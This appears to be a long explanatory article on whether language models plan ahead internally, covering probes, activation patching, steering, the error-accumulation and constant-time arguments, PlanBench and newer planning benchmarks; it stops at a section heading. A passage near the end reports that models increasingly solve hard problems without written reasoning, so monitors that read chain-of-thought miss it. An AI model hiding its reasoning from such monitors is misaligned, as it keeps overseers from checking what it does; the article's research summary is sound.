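# Do language models plan ahead? Internal evidence against the next-token-only reading

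## What planning ahead would mean in a model that writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often stay coherent over long stretches of text. Their stories reach an ending, their programs use variables set up earlier, and their verse rhymes. Researchers disagree about how they manage this. One view is that the model picks each piece to suit the text so far and computes nothing about what comes later. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described this picture of a sophisticated autocomplete as the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters". The other view is that the model internally represents words it has not yet written, and that this representation helps select the words that come before them.

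The evidence comes from the insides of language models and from networks that play chess and other games. "Planning" and "only predicts the next token" can each refer to several different claims, and whether the evidence counts for or against planning depends on which ones are meant.

### How a transformer generates text

The unit of text is the token, which is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as an example of a single token, and "un", "believ" and "able" as examples of word pieces. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of all possible tokens, before they train the model.

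Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A simple loop around the model picks one of them, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run is a forward pass, and each forward pass yields one new token. The name for this procedure is autoregressive generation. Mathematically, it splits the probability of a whole text into a product:

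P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The equation holds for any distribution over texts, even one produced by a writer who plans every sentence in advance, so generating one token at a time does not by itself rule out planning.

The network inside the loop is usually a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer is a stack of layers that holds a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, at each token position. Every layer updates that vector. Ma and Rui (2026) label each hidden state by its layer and position in *Where's the Plan?*, so a 20-token text in a 60-layer model has 1,200 of them. The updates are made by multi-layer perceptron layers, which process information within a single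 position, and attention layers, which move information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

In these models, each position can attend to the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones. After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

The hidden state at a line break depends only on the text up to the line break, so anything it holds about the following line is a forecast. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying representations of the future, likewise says that the future can inform a present computation only through information already available. The hidden state also remains available after the model produces its next token, since every later position can still read it. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's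 the Plan?*, 2026) found two attention heads, units within the attention layers, that attend to the end of a couplet's first line from every token of the second. A network could therefore store something at the line break that only becomes useful eight tokens later.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "it only predicts the next token" can describe what a model outputs, what its developers trained it to do, or what it computes internally.

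The phrase "one token at a time" accurately describes a language model's output. Murray Shanahan defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he describes a chatbot as that function inside a loop that samples tokens and a second loop that takes turns with the user. This definition specifies the function's input and output, but not how it gets from one to the other. Similarly, we can't tell whether a chess program examined the next ten moves just from the fact that it outputs one move at a time.

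"Next-token prediction" is a mostly accurate description of how models are trained. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, and at each position they penalise it more the lower the probability it gave to the actual next token. During this stage the model always receives the correct earlier tokens rather than its own guesses, a method known as teacher forcing (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). The description fits later training less well, because developers go on to optimise models for answering questions, giving advice and pleasing users, as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. Some developers also change the main stage of training. *LightMTP* (2026) describes a method in which the model must predict several future tokens, which adds an explicit pressure to look a short way ahead.

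*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss can yield a model whose output matches the training text over runs of many tokens. The proof is by contradiction. If some test could tell the model's longer runs from real ones, one could use that test to lower the next-token loss further, so the loss was not yet at its minimum. The theorem is about the model's output, and a model could satisfy it with or without planning internally. It is a separate question whether training rewards a network for pre-caching, which means computing something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones.

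The next-token-only reading is the disputed claim that a language model internally computes only what it needs to choose the immediate next token. Neither the form of the output nor the training objective implies this. People often trace the reading to a sentence in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where Shanahan writes that a bare model has no real knowledge because sequence prediction is "all it does, at a fundamental level". But in the same paper, Shanahan leaves the internal mechanisms open ("whatever they are") and objects to describing them in terms of belief. Two years later, Shanahan disowned the interpretation of that sentence as meaning that a model is *just* a next-token predictor.

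Grzankowski and colleagues reject the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors for two reasons. First, a thing's function can change as it is developed. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as a toy. Similarly, further training turns a next-token predictor into something that answers questions. Second, next-token prediction can't explain why one model is good on baseball and poor on baking while another is not, because both models do it. The difference comes from the network of associations among tokens that each model has learned. These are good reasons to describe models at more than one level, but they do not establish that models plan. A model could track every association among the tokens already in the text without representing any word to come.

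### A couplet and two accounts of it

The standard example in this debate is a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave this opening line to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the Claude family:

> He saw a carrot and had to grab it

The model completed the couplet with a second line:

> His hunger was like a starving rabbit

The last word must rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot.

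On one account, the model improvises. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" without having chosen an ending, then picks a word that fits when it reaches the last position. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected improvisation to involve two parallel paths that meet at the final word, one favouring words that make sense and the other favouring words that rhyme. This could work quite well, since a carrot and "starving" make an animal a likely continuation, and the rhyme narrows down which animal. But a line written this way can reach a point where no sensible word rhymes.

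The other account is planning. At the line break, before the word "His", the network already represents "rabbit" as a candidate ending, and it produces "like a starving" partly because those words lead there. (The experiments of Lindsey and colleagues favoured this account for Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

The finished couplet fits either account. Sion calls this problem behavioural underdetermination and illustrates it with an agent at a junction. The agent may turn left because it compared both paths, used a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed a local rule, but an observer sees the same turn in each case. A network might also combine the two accounts, settling the rhyme sound at the line break but the word itself only at "starving". A claim of planning therefore has to specify what the network represents, how early it does so, and what the representation does.

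### Definitions of forward and backward planning

Two papers from 2026 define planning precisely enough to test for it. Both split it into a forward part, from the present to a goal, and a backward part, from the goal to the words that should precede it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model that has read *n* tokens as engaging in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept *t* that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so at least two tokens ahead. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to output a context that "licenses" *t*, meaning words after which *t* fits.

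Maar and colleagues define forward planning as forming representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal tokens at later positions, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They count planning as successful when the representations causally affect whether the goal tokens appear, and when the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely. They also distinguish implicit planning, which takes place in hidden states, from explicit planning, in which the model writes out its plan as text. Only implicit planning is in dispute, since models can clearly write out plans.

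The definitions differ in three ways, each of which can change whether a model counts as planning. First, Hanna and Ameisen make causation part of forward planning itself, whereas Maar and colleagues require only that a representation encode the goal and treat causation as part of whether the planning succeeds. Second, Hanna and Ameisen require the goal to be a specific token or concept, while "properties of goal tokens" covers a whole family of rhymes, such as all words ending in "-ight". Third, the definitions differ on what counts as backward planning. Suppose that changing a representation alters the middle of a line, but the altered words suit the new ending no better than the old ones did. Maar and colleagues would count this as failed backward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as backward planning at all.

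In forward planning, a model holds a representation of a later word that helps cause it to produce that word. In backward planning, the model uses that same representation to choose the earlier words that lead to the later one.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Much of the disagreement over planning comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one, so it helps to set out the claims in order of strength.

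| Claim | What it means for the carrot couplet |
|---|---|
| Later words are decodable | Researchers can predict from the hidden state at the line break that the next line will end in "rabbit" |
| The representation causes the later word | Removing or replacing that information changes the last word |
| The representation shapes the words between | The same change also alters "like a starving", so that the line leads up to its new ending |
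| The network compares alternatives | The network represents several endings, such as "rabbit" and "habit", and selects one by weighing them against each other |

Ma and Rui have names for the two weaker claims. A hidden state contains a *planning-compatible representation* if one can decode the future rhyme from it substantially better than from the states at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing it with the hidden state from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's *backward planning* corresponds to shaping the words in between. Researchers who study game-playing networks usually call the comparison of alternatives *search*.

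Hanna and Ameisen give two cases to show that decodability and causation are not enough to establish planning. In the first, a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe (a small model trained to read information out of hidden states) could predict from the hidden state at "2" that "6" will come two tokens later. The model doesn't need to represent 6 at that point, because it can add two at each step. The probe can decode the later number without the model having a plan, because it can learn from many examples that "2" goes with a later "6".

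The same example shows how a causal test can mislead. If a researcher replaced the hidden state at "2" with the one at "12", the model would presumably write 14, then 16, then 18. The later numbers would change, but only because the model had written a different first number and continued from it. A test therefore shows that a representation causes a later word only if disturbing the hidden state changes that word by altering information about it.

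Their other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" at the position of "Texas", two tokens before it writes the name, and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. That would satisfy the condition for forward planning. Backward planning would also require the "Austin" representation to cause the word "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing what the capital of Texas is, so it has only retrieved the answer early. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant" and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". A model that gets the article right because it has already represented the noun plans backward over a distance of one word.

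Evidence that a network compares alternatives is harder to get, because the path not taken never appears in the output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes close by measuring how much information a model's hidden states carried about a correct path the model did not choose, relative to an unrelated decoy. In a model trained on next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on a short path-finding task and 1.45 on a longer one, so some trace of the unchosen path was present, much more clearly in the short task. This shows that information about an alternative can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model weighed that alternative. Sion reserves the word deliberation for this stronger process, in which a system examines candidate outcomes, evaluates them and selects an action through the comparison.

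Sion's experiments show how a probe can mislead. In one design, a probe that could identify the chosen option could also identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of small symbolic worlds that kept the choice the same and varied which unchosen option continued. In a condition designed to remove the shortcut, decoding accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. Sion does not conclude that the alternatives were absent, because the result applies only to that probe and that task.

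A later claim among the four can hold without all the earlier ones. For example, a network might compare "rabbit" with "habit" at the line break but not shape the words in between, writing a middle that would suit either.

### Probes, patching and steering

Three methods supply most of the evidence.

Researchers train a probe to predict some fact, such as the last word of the next line, from a model's hidden states. Ma and Rui use the simplest kind, a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state **h** by a matrix of learned weights *W*, adds a vector *b*, and turns the result into probabilities: softmax(*W***h** + *b*). If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the information can be extracted from the hidden states, but the model itself may not use it. The hidden state at a line break that attends strongly to "grab it" will carry traces of that sound even if no later computation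 uses them, and a probe can learn which endings tend to go with such traces. Flexible probes can also score well by memorising their training labels.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example the carrot line and a line that ends in "fright", and copies the hidden state at one layer and position of the second run into the first. If the carrot couplet now ends in "night", the state at that position carried rhyme information that the model relies on. Patching usually replaces the entire vector, so a success does not reveal which part of it mattered. A new last word also does not show that the words before it changed to fit it. A failure applies only to the layer and position patched, because later positions may take the rhyme directly from "grab it", which the patch did not change.

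Another test by Hanna and Ameisen shows that probing and patching can give very different results. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, using the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of the new sentence. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, at all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal did not change. Much of the information the probe used evidently did not determine the animal. However, the earlier tokens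 of the story were still in place, and the model may have drawn on them. The models' sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal, since a phrase like "small, curious" suits many animals besides a fox.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state instead of replacing it. Maar and colleagues take the mean hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the mean for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token should push the next line from the "sick" rhyme toward the "pain" rhyme. Researchers can also raise or lower individual features, which are directions or learned units that stand for a recognisable concept such as "rabbit". This is more selective than patching a whole hidden state, and suppressing a feature tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it. A large enough push can produce behaviour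 that the model would not show by itself. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too hard made models output the target word where it did not fit, or output nothing else.

Whether an intervention is evidence of planning depends partly on where it is made. Steering the final word of a couplet's first line from "sick" toward "pain" may only change the cue, since a model that improvised its ending would attend to "pain" and rhyme with it. A changed ending is therefore consistent with both planning and improvisation. Maar and colleagues reason that if a position held no representation of a later word, changing that position would not alter the later word in a predictable way, but this does not hold when the position is the rhyme word itself. Intervening at the line break gives better evidence, because the rhyme word has passed and the new line has not begun. Changed words in the middle of the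 second line are also better evidence of planning than a changed last word.

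## Arguments and tests that say language models cannot plan ahead

Most of the case against planning is made without examining the network's internals. Some sceptics argue from the way language models produce text, and others from the models' poor results on planning problems. The arguments about text production would apply to any model of this kind, but the test results concern particular models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and later models have done far better on many of the same problems.

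### The error-accumulation argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known argument in talks from 2023. A model that writes one token at a time cannot take a token back. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

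With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a model that gets 99 tokens in 100 right would fail on most 100-token answers. The chance falls to about 0.7% at 500 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign, and he has argued for systems that plan by predicting the results of their possible actions.

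The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot repair them.

LeCun's formula assumes that token errors are independent, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. A model might make no errors on nine questions out of ten and have a 10% chance of getting each token wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 1% per token, but its errors would all fall in one tenth of its answers. About 90% of its 100-token answers would therefore be correct, compared with 37% under LeCun's formula.

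Assuming that every token carries the same risk of error makes long answers look less reliable than they are. Many tokens are nearly determined by the text before them, such as the second half of a long word or the bracket that closes an expression. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The exponent should be the number of decisions, which need not grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

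The assumption that researchers have tested most directly is that a model cannot repair its errors. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" can write on the next line that this is wrong and give 56. If it corrects nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and a 100-token answer comes out right about 90% of the time. A defender of the formula could reply that *e* was only meant to cover errors that no later token can undo. That makes the formula more plausible, but then *e* can't be estimated from the rate of visible errors, and there is no particular reason to put it at 1%.

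In 2024 there was good evidence that models could not repair their errors. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own attempts over several rounds, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them. The researchers saw no reason to expect useful criticism from models trained only on correct data, not on corrections. This explanation attributes the weakness to the training data, which developers can change. For example, *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) presents a training method meant to teach models to recover from mistakes.

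Long plans from newer models are hard to reconcile with a fatal error rate near 1% per action. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) checked plans from several models with a validation program that rejects any plan containing an illegal action. Several valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If each action had carried an independent 1% risk of ruining the plan, the chance of completing the longest one would have been about 1 in 35 million. These plans are successes selected from many attempts, so they don't give the average error rate. The models also reasoned in writing first and may have corrected mistakes there, but the argument rules out such corrections.

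Planning would itself change the error rate. By choosing "rabbit" early, a model would avoid the dead ends that come with improvising a couplet. Treating *e* as fixed and high assumes that the model does little planning, which is the point in dispute. And even a model whose long answers usually went wrong could represent a word eight tokens ahead. (A related worry is that teacher forcing never shows a model its own mistakes during training.)

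### The constant-time argument

Kambhampati and colleagues made a different argument, based on how transformers run. A model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, but principled reasoning takes longer on harder problems. They concluded that a system that produces each token in constant time "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They compared language models to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thought.

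Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a program can eventually confirm any theorem that does follow but may run forever on one that does not. A language model would answer "yes" or "no" just as quickly in either case.

The example shows that a forward pass is not a complete theorem prover, but the same is true of any reasoner with limited time. A logician with one hour cannot answer every such question correctly either, and we would not conclude from this that logicians do not reason.

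"Constant time" is also slightly inaccurate. Attention compares the current position with all the earlier ones, so the amount of arithmetic grows with the length of the text. But the number of layers stays constant, and this limits sequential computation. Each layer can build on the results of the layers below it, so a 60-layer model can carry out at most 60 successive rounds of computation before it produces a token.

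A prompt might list 200 boxes, each containing the number of another box, and ask which box you reach after 100 moves from a given box. Each move depends on the result of the one before, so a model that made one move per layer would run out of layers before it finished. It might instead work out two-move jumps for all the boxes in parallel, then four-move jumps, then eight-move jumps, and finish in about seven rounds, but not every problem has a shortcut like that.

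Storing intermediate results at earlier positions does not remove the limit. In a standard transformer, layer 30 at the current position can read what earlier positions computed below layer 30, but not what they computed above it, so a chain of hidden computation that spans many tokens still passes through each layer only once. But a written token re-enters the network at the bottom, and the next pass can start from it. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of working can therefore perform up to about 60,000 successive rounds of computation. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that asking for step-by-step working, or training a model on it, changes the original task.

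Their argument is best read as a claim about a single forward pass, and a fixed limit on computation leaves room for modest planning. A chess program that examined exactly 1,000 future positions before every move would spend roughly the same time on each move. It would miss deep combinations but would still be looking ahead. Maar and colleagues accept that the constant-time argument applies to planning in hidden states, but reply that models could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways. They note that people are poor at planning in general yet plan ahead as they speak. Choosing the rhythm and rhyme of the next line does not take much planning ability, and earlier poetry programs did it with fairly simple tools.

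Some newer models also depart from the premise. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the Ouro models at different numbers of loops. Going from four loops to eight doubles the depth of computation behind each token, yet on most tasks the models wrote about as many tokens as before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer too (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, LessWrong). If the number of loops is set in advance, looping raises the limit on computation per token, but the limit is still fixed.

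### GPT-4's failures in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The best-known early examples of planning failure come from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version of GPT-4. The paper is famous for praising the model, but one chapter describes weaknesses that the researchers attributed to writing one word at a time.

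One test used sums of the form A × B + C × D with single-digit numbers. GPT-4 got 58% of them right when it answered immediately, but when prompted to write out the intermediate steps, it made no errors even with numbers up to 40. Another test asked for a short poem whose last line repeated the first line's words in reverse order. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first line, and its reversal at the end was ungrammatical. The researchers distinguished incremental tasks, which a writer can complete piece by piece, from discontinuous tasks, which need an idea about the whole before the writing starts. GPT-4 did much worse on the discontinuous tasks.

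The sums mainly test how much a model can compute before it writes the first digit, so they illustrate the limit on depth. They involve no later word that should shape an earlier one. The poem is much closer to a test of backward planning, since the model must choose the first line with the last in view. GPT-4 evidently did not do that. But finding a sentence that reads properly in both directions is far harder than finding a rhyme, and many human writers would need several drafts. The failure therefore shows a limit on what GPT-4 could plan in early 2023, but it doesn't rule out the much simpler planning needed for a rhyming couplet.

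### PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues, from the same Arizona State group as Kambhampati, built PlanBench (2023) to measure how often models fail at planning, which isolated examples can't show. It draws on automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. Because the rules are formal, a computer can check whether a plan works.

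Its main task is Blocksworld. The model reads a description of a few stacks of lettered blocks and must say how to rearrange them into a given pattern. The four allowed actions are picking up a block from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another, and unstacking one. The hand that moves the blocks can hold only one at a time and can't take a block that has another on top (*Search, Fail, Recover*). The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025). Each can be solved in 16 actions or fewer.

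Suppose that block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that started with "A on B" would move C to the table and place A on B. It would then have to take A off again, because B has to go onto C first. The task seems to require looking ahead because achieving one part of the goal too early can block another.

PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but removes the verbal clues by renaming the objects and relations (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. A model that relied on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the renamed version.

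Kambhampati and colleagues report these results for prompts in plain English with no worked example:

| Model | Blocksworld, solved out of 600 | Mystery Blocksworld, solved out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 (35%) | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 (40%) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 (36%) | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 (59%) | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 (34%) | 0 |

With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 renamed problems, the best score. Across a wider set of planning tasks, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor training them further on planning problems helped much.

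Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the models were closer to retrieving remembered plans than to planning. They distinguish knowing a domain (which actions exist, what each one requires and changes) from assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. A model can give sensible advice about planning a wedding because nobody checks whether the steps conflict. When they relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered, the models' plans improved.

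For those models, retrieval explains the collapse on renamed problems well. A weaker possible explanation is that renaming makes every sentence of the prompt strange, so a model may fail to track where the blocks are before it chooses an action. PlanBench scores only the finished plan, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent models have largely overturned the PlanBench results, though not uniformly. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models on four PlanBench tasks without a planning program to help them. On Mystery Blocksworld, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. On a disguised version of a delivery task, they solved 97.5% and 7.3% respectively. The older and smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% over the four tasks, compared with about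 28% for GPT-5.4.

A newer model scoring so far below a smaller relative suggests that these scores depend on more than general ability. The marking may also have added some noise. GPT-5 mini judged each plan against a reference answer, although a planning problem usually has many valid solutions, and the researchers describe language models as brittle judges. Even so, a score of 97% on problems where the best models of 2024 scored close to zero shows that at least one language model can handle them.

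Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed over 1,000 actions. The models received the formal rules, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use tools. For comparison, the researchers gave conventional planning programs 30 minutes per problem. The strongest of these programs was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. The researchers also made disguised versions of the problems by replacing every name with a random string.

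| System | Standard problems, solved out of 360 | Disguised problems, solved out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard problems than any of the planning programs. Its score fell by under 6% when the names were removed, while GPT-5's fell by about a quarter. If Gemini had relied mainly on familiar words to retrieve answers, its score should have collapsed as GPT-4's did.

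Memory of similar puzzles may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro solve the disguised problems, but it cannot account for most of the model's success. In its written reasoning, the model often identified the domain in four of the eight cases, for example recognising Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from the structure of its rules alone. In the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the normal names.

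The planning programs kept some advantages. They solved about twice as many problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Rovers domain, and they often needed only seconds on a single processor, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planning programs remain clearly better at the harder task of finding the shortest one.

### Planning in writing and planning inside a forward pass

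The models in these tests could write at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned explicitly in this way, writing much more on the disguised problems than on the standard ones and sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The high scores refute the claim that language models cannot produce valid plans, but not the constant-time argument, which is about what a network can do without writing anything down.

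Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares written reasoning to scratch paper. Someone multiplying two large numbers mentally soon has too many partial results to keep track of, but with a pencil they can write each one down and move on. A model's output works the same way, since each written step is available to every later forward pass.

Written and hidden planning can overlap. When researchers put a hint toward a wrong answer into a prompt, models often write out reasoning that leads to that answer without mentioning the hint. Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of implicit planning because, on their reading, the model must already have represented the answer before it wrote the reasoning. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the hint stays in the prompt and each step of the reasoning could draw on it directly, with no stored representation of the final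 answer.

Measurements of what models can solve without written reasoning are more directly relevant to the constant-time argument, and they have risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, studies this because developers often check an AI system's behaviour by reading its reasoning, and these checks miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make these checks possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

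The institute had models answer mathematics problems without written working, and graded each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of human solving time, not of how long the models ran.

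Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that some changes in architecture also improve it. A base model has been through only the main stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. draganover gathered evidence from several sources and also found a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. Models that are better at predicting the next token can, on the whole, do more work without writing it out.

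These findings greatly weaken the constant-time argument as a practical claim. Whatever its theoretical limit, a fixed-depth pass can solve mathematics problems that take a talented student most of an hour. The findings are much weaker evidence against the next-token-only reading, because when a model answers a problem with a single number, that number is only the next token or the next few. All the hidden computation could serve that immediate output, without any representation of a later word influencing an earlier one. A model could be very good at solving problems without writing out its steps and still choose the end of every couplet only when it gets there.

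### What success or failure on a planning task shows

A model can fail a Blocksworld problem because it misread the rules, lost track of which block was where, looked two moves ahead when the problem needed five, or found a good plan but made a mistake while writing it out. In the last two cases, it planned and still failed. A low score is good evidence that a model cannot plan well enough for that task under those conditions. Concluding that the model does not plan at all requires assuming that any amount of planning would have been enough to succeed.

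That assumption is especially doubtful for planning in hidden states. A Blocksworld solution can take up to 16 actions, each of which must be legal after the ones before it, while a rhyming line requires the network to keep a representation of one word or sound for about eight tokens. GPT-4 failed almost completely on Mystery Blocksworld, but it could still have planned every rhyme it wrote. Low scores also become weaker evidence about language models in general as newer models improve. GPT-3.5 solved none of the competition problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, though both write one token at a time.

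Success is just as hard to interpret. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This method always works. In the three-block example, it means taking C off A, placing B on C, and then placing A on B. A simple rule gives each move from the current arrangement and the goal, without representing later moves or comparing alternatives. A model can therefore score high on a standard planning test without looking ahead. The models also did particularly well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, and such a pattern is easy to continue without planning.

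Some written reasoning does contain real search, as when a model proposes a move, reaches a dead end and tries another. But this search takes place in the text, and a network that chose each token without regard to later ones could in principle carry it out, much as a clerk can work through a long calculation by following the instruction for each line.

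## What next-token training rewards

Next-token training can reward a model for preparing something that only later tokens need. Although it scores each position only on the token that comes next, a transformer's later predictions depend on its earlier hidden states, and training adjusts the computation behind both. Researchers have tested how strong this reward is in ordinary text by removing it and measuring how much performance drops. They have also found simple tasks in which next-token training produces no foresight.

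### How a later error changes an earlier computation

A network's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the total penalty would change if each weight changed slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the contributions of different positions, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat each position as if it had its own copy. Let θᵢ be the copy at position *i* and ℓⱼ the loss at position *j*. The gradient of the total loss over *n* positions is then a double sum:

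∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with *i* running from 1 to *n* and *j* from *i* to *n*

Each term measures how the computation at position *i* affected the penalty at position *j*. There are no terms with *j* smaller than *i*, because later computation cannot affect earlier predictions. In a grid of all the terms, the diagonal contains those with *j* equal to *i*, which measure a position's effect on its own next-token prediction. The off-diagonal terms, with *j* greater than *i*, exist because the attention layers at position *j* draw on the hidden state at position *i*. The penalty at *j* therefore depends partly on what the network computed at *i*, and the gradient passes back from *j* to *i* through attention.

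Suppose the carrot couplet appears in the training data and the model gives "rabbit" too low a probability. Part of the correction applies to the computation at "starving", where the model made the prediction. Another part passes back through attention to the computation at the line break. If a slightly different computation there would have made "rabbit" more likely, training shifts the weights toward that computation, even if that computation doesn't help predict the next word, "His".

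A 64-token text has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but these counts don't measure how strong the terms are. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights. The part from immediate predictions was consistently larger than the part from later ones.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

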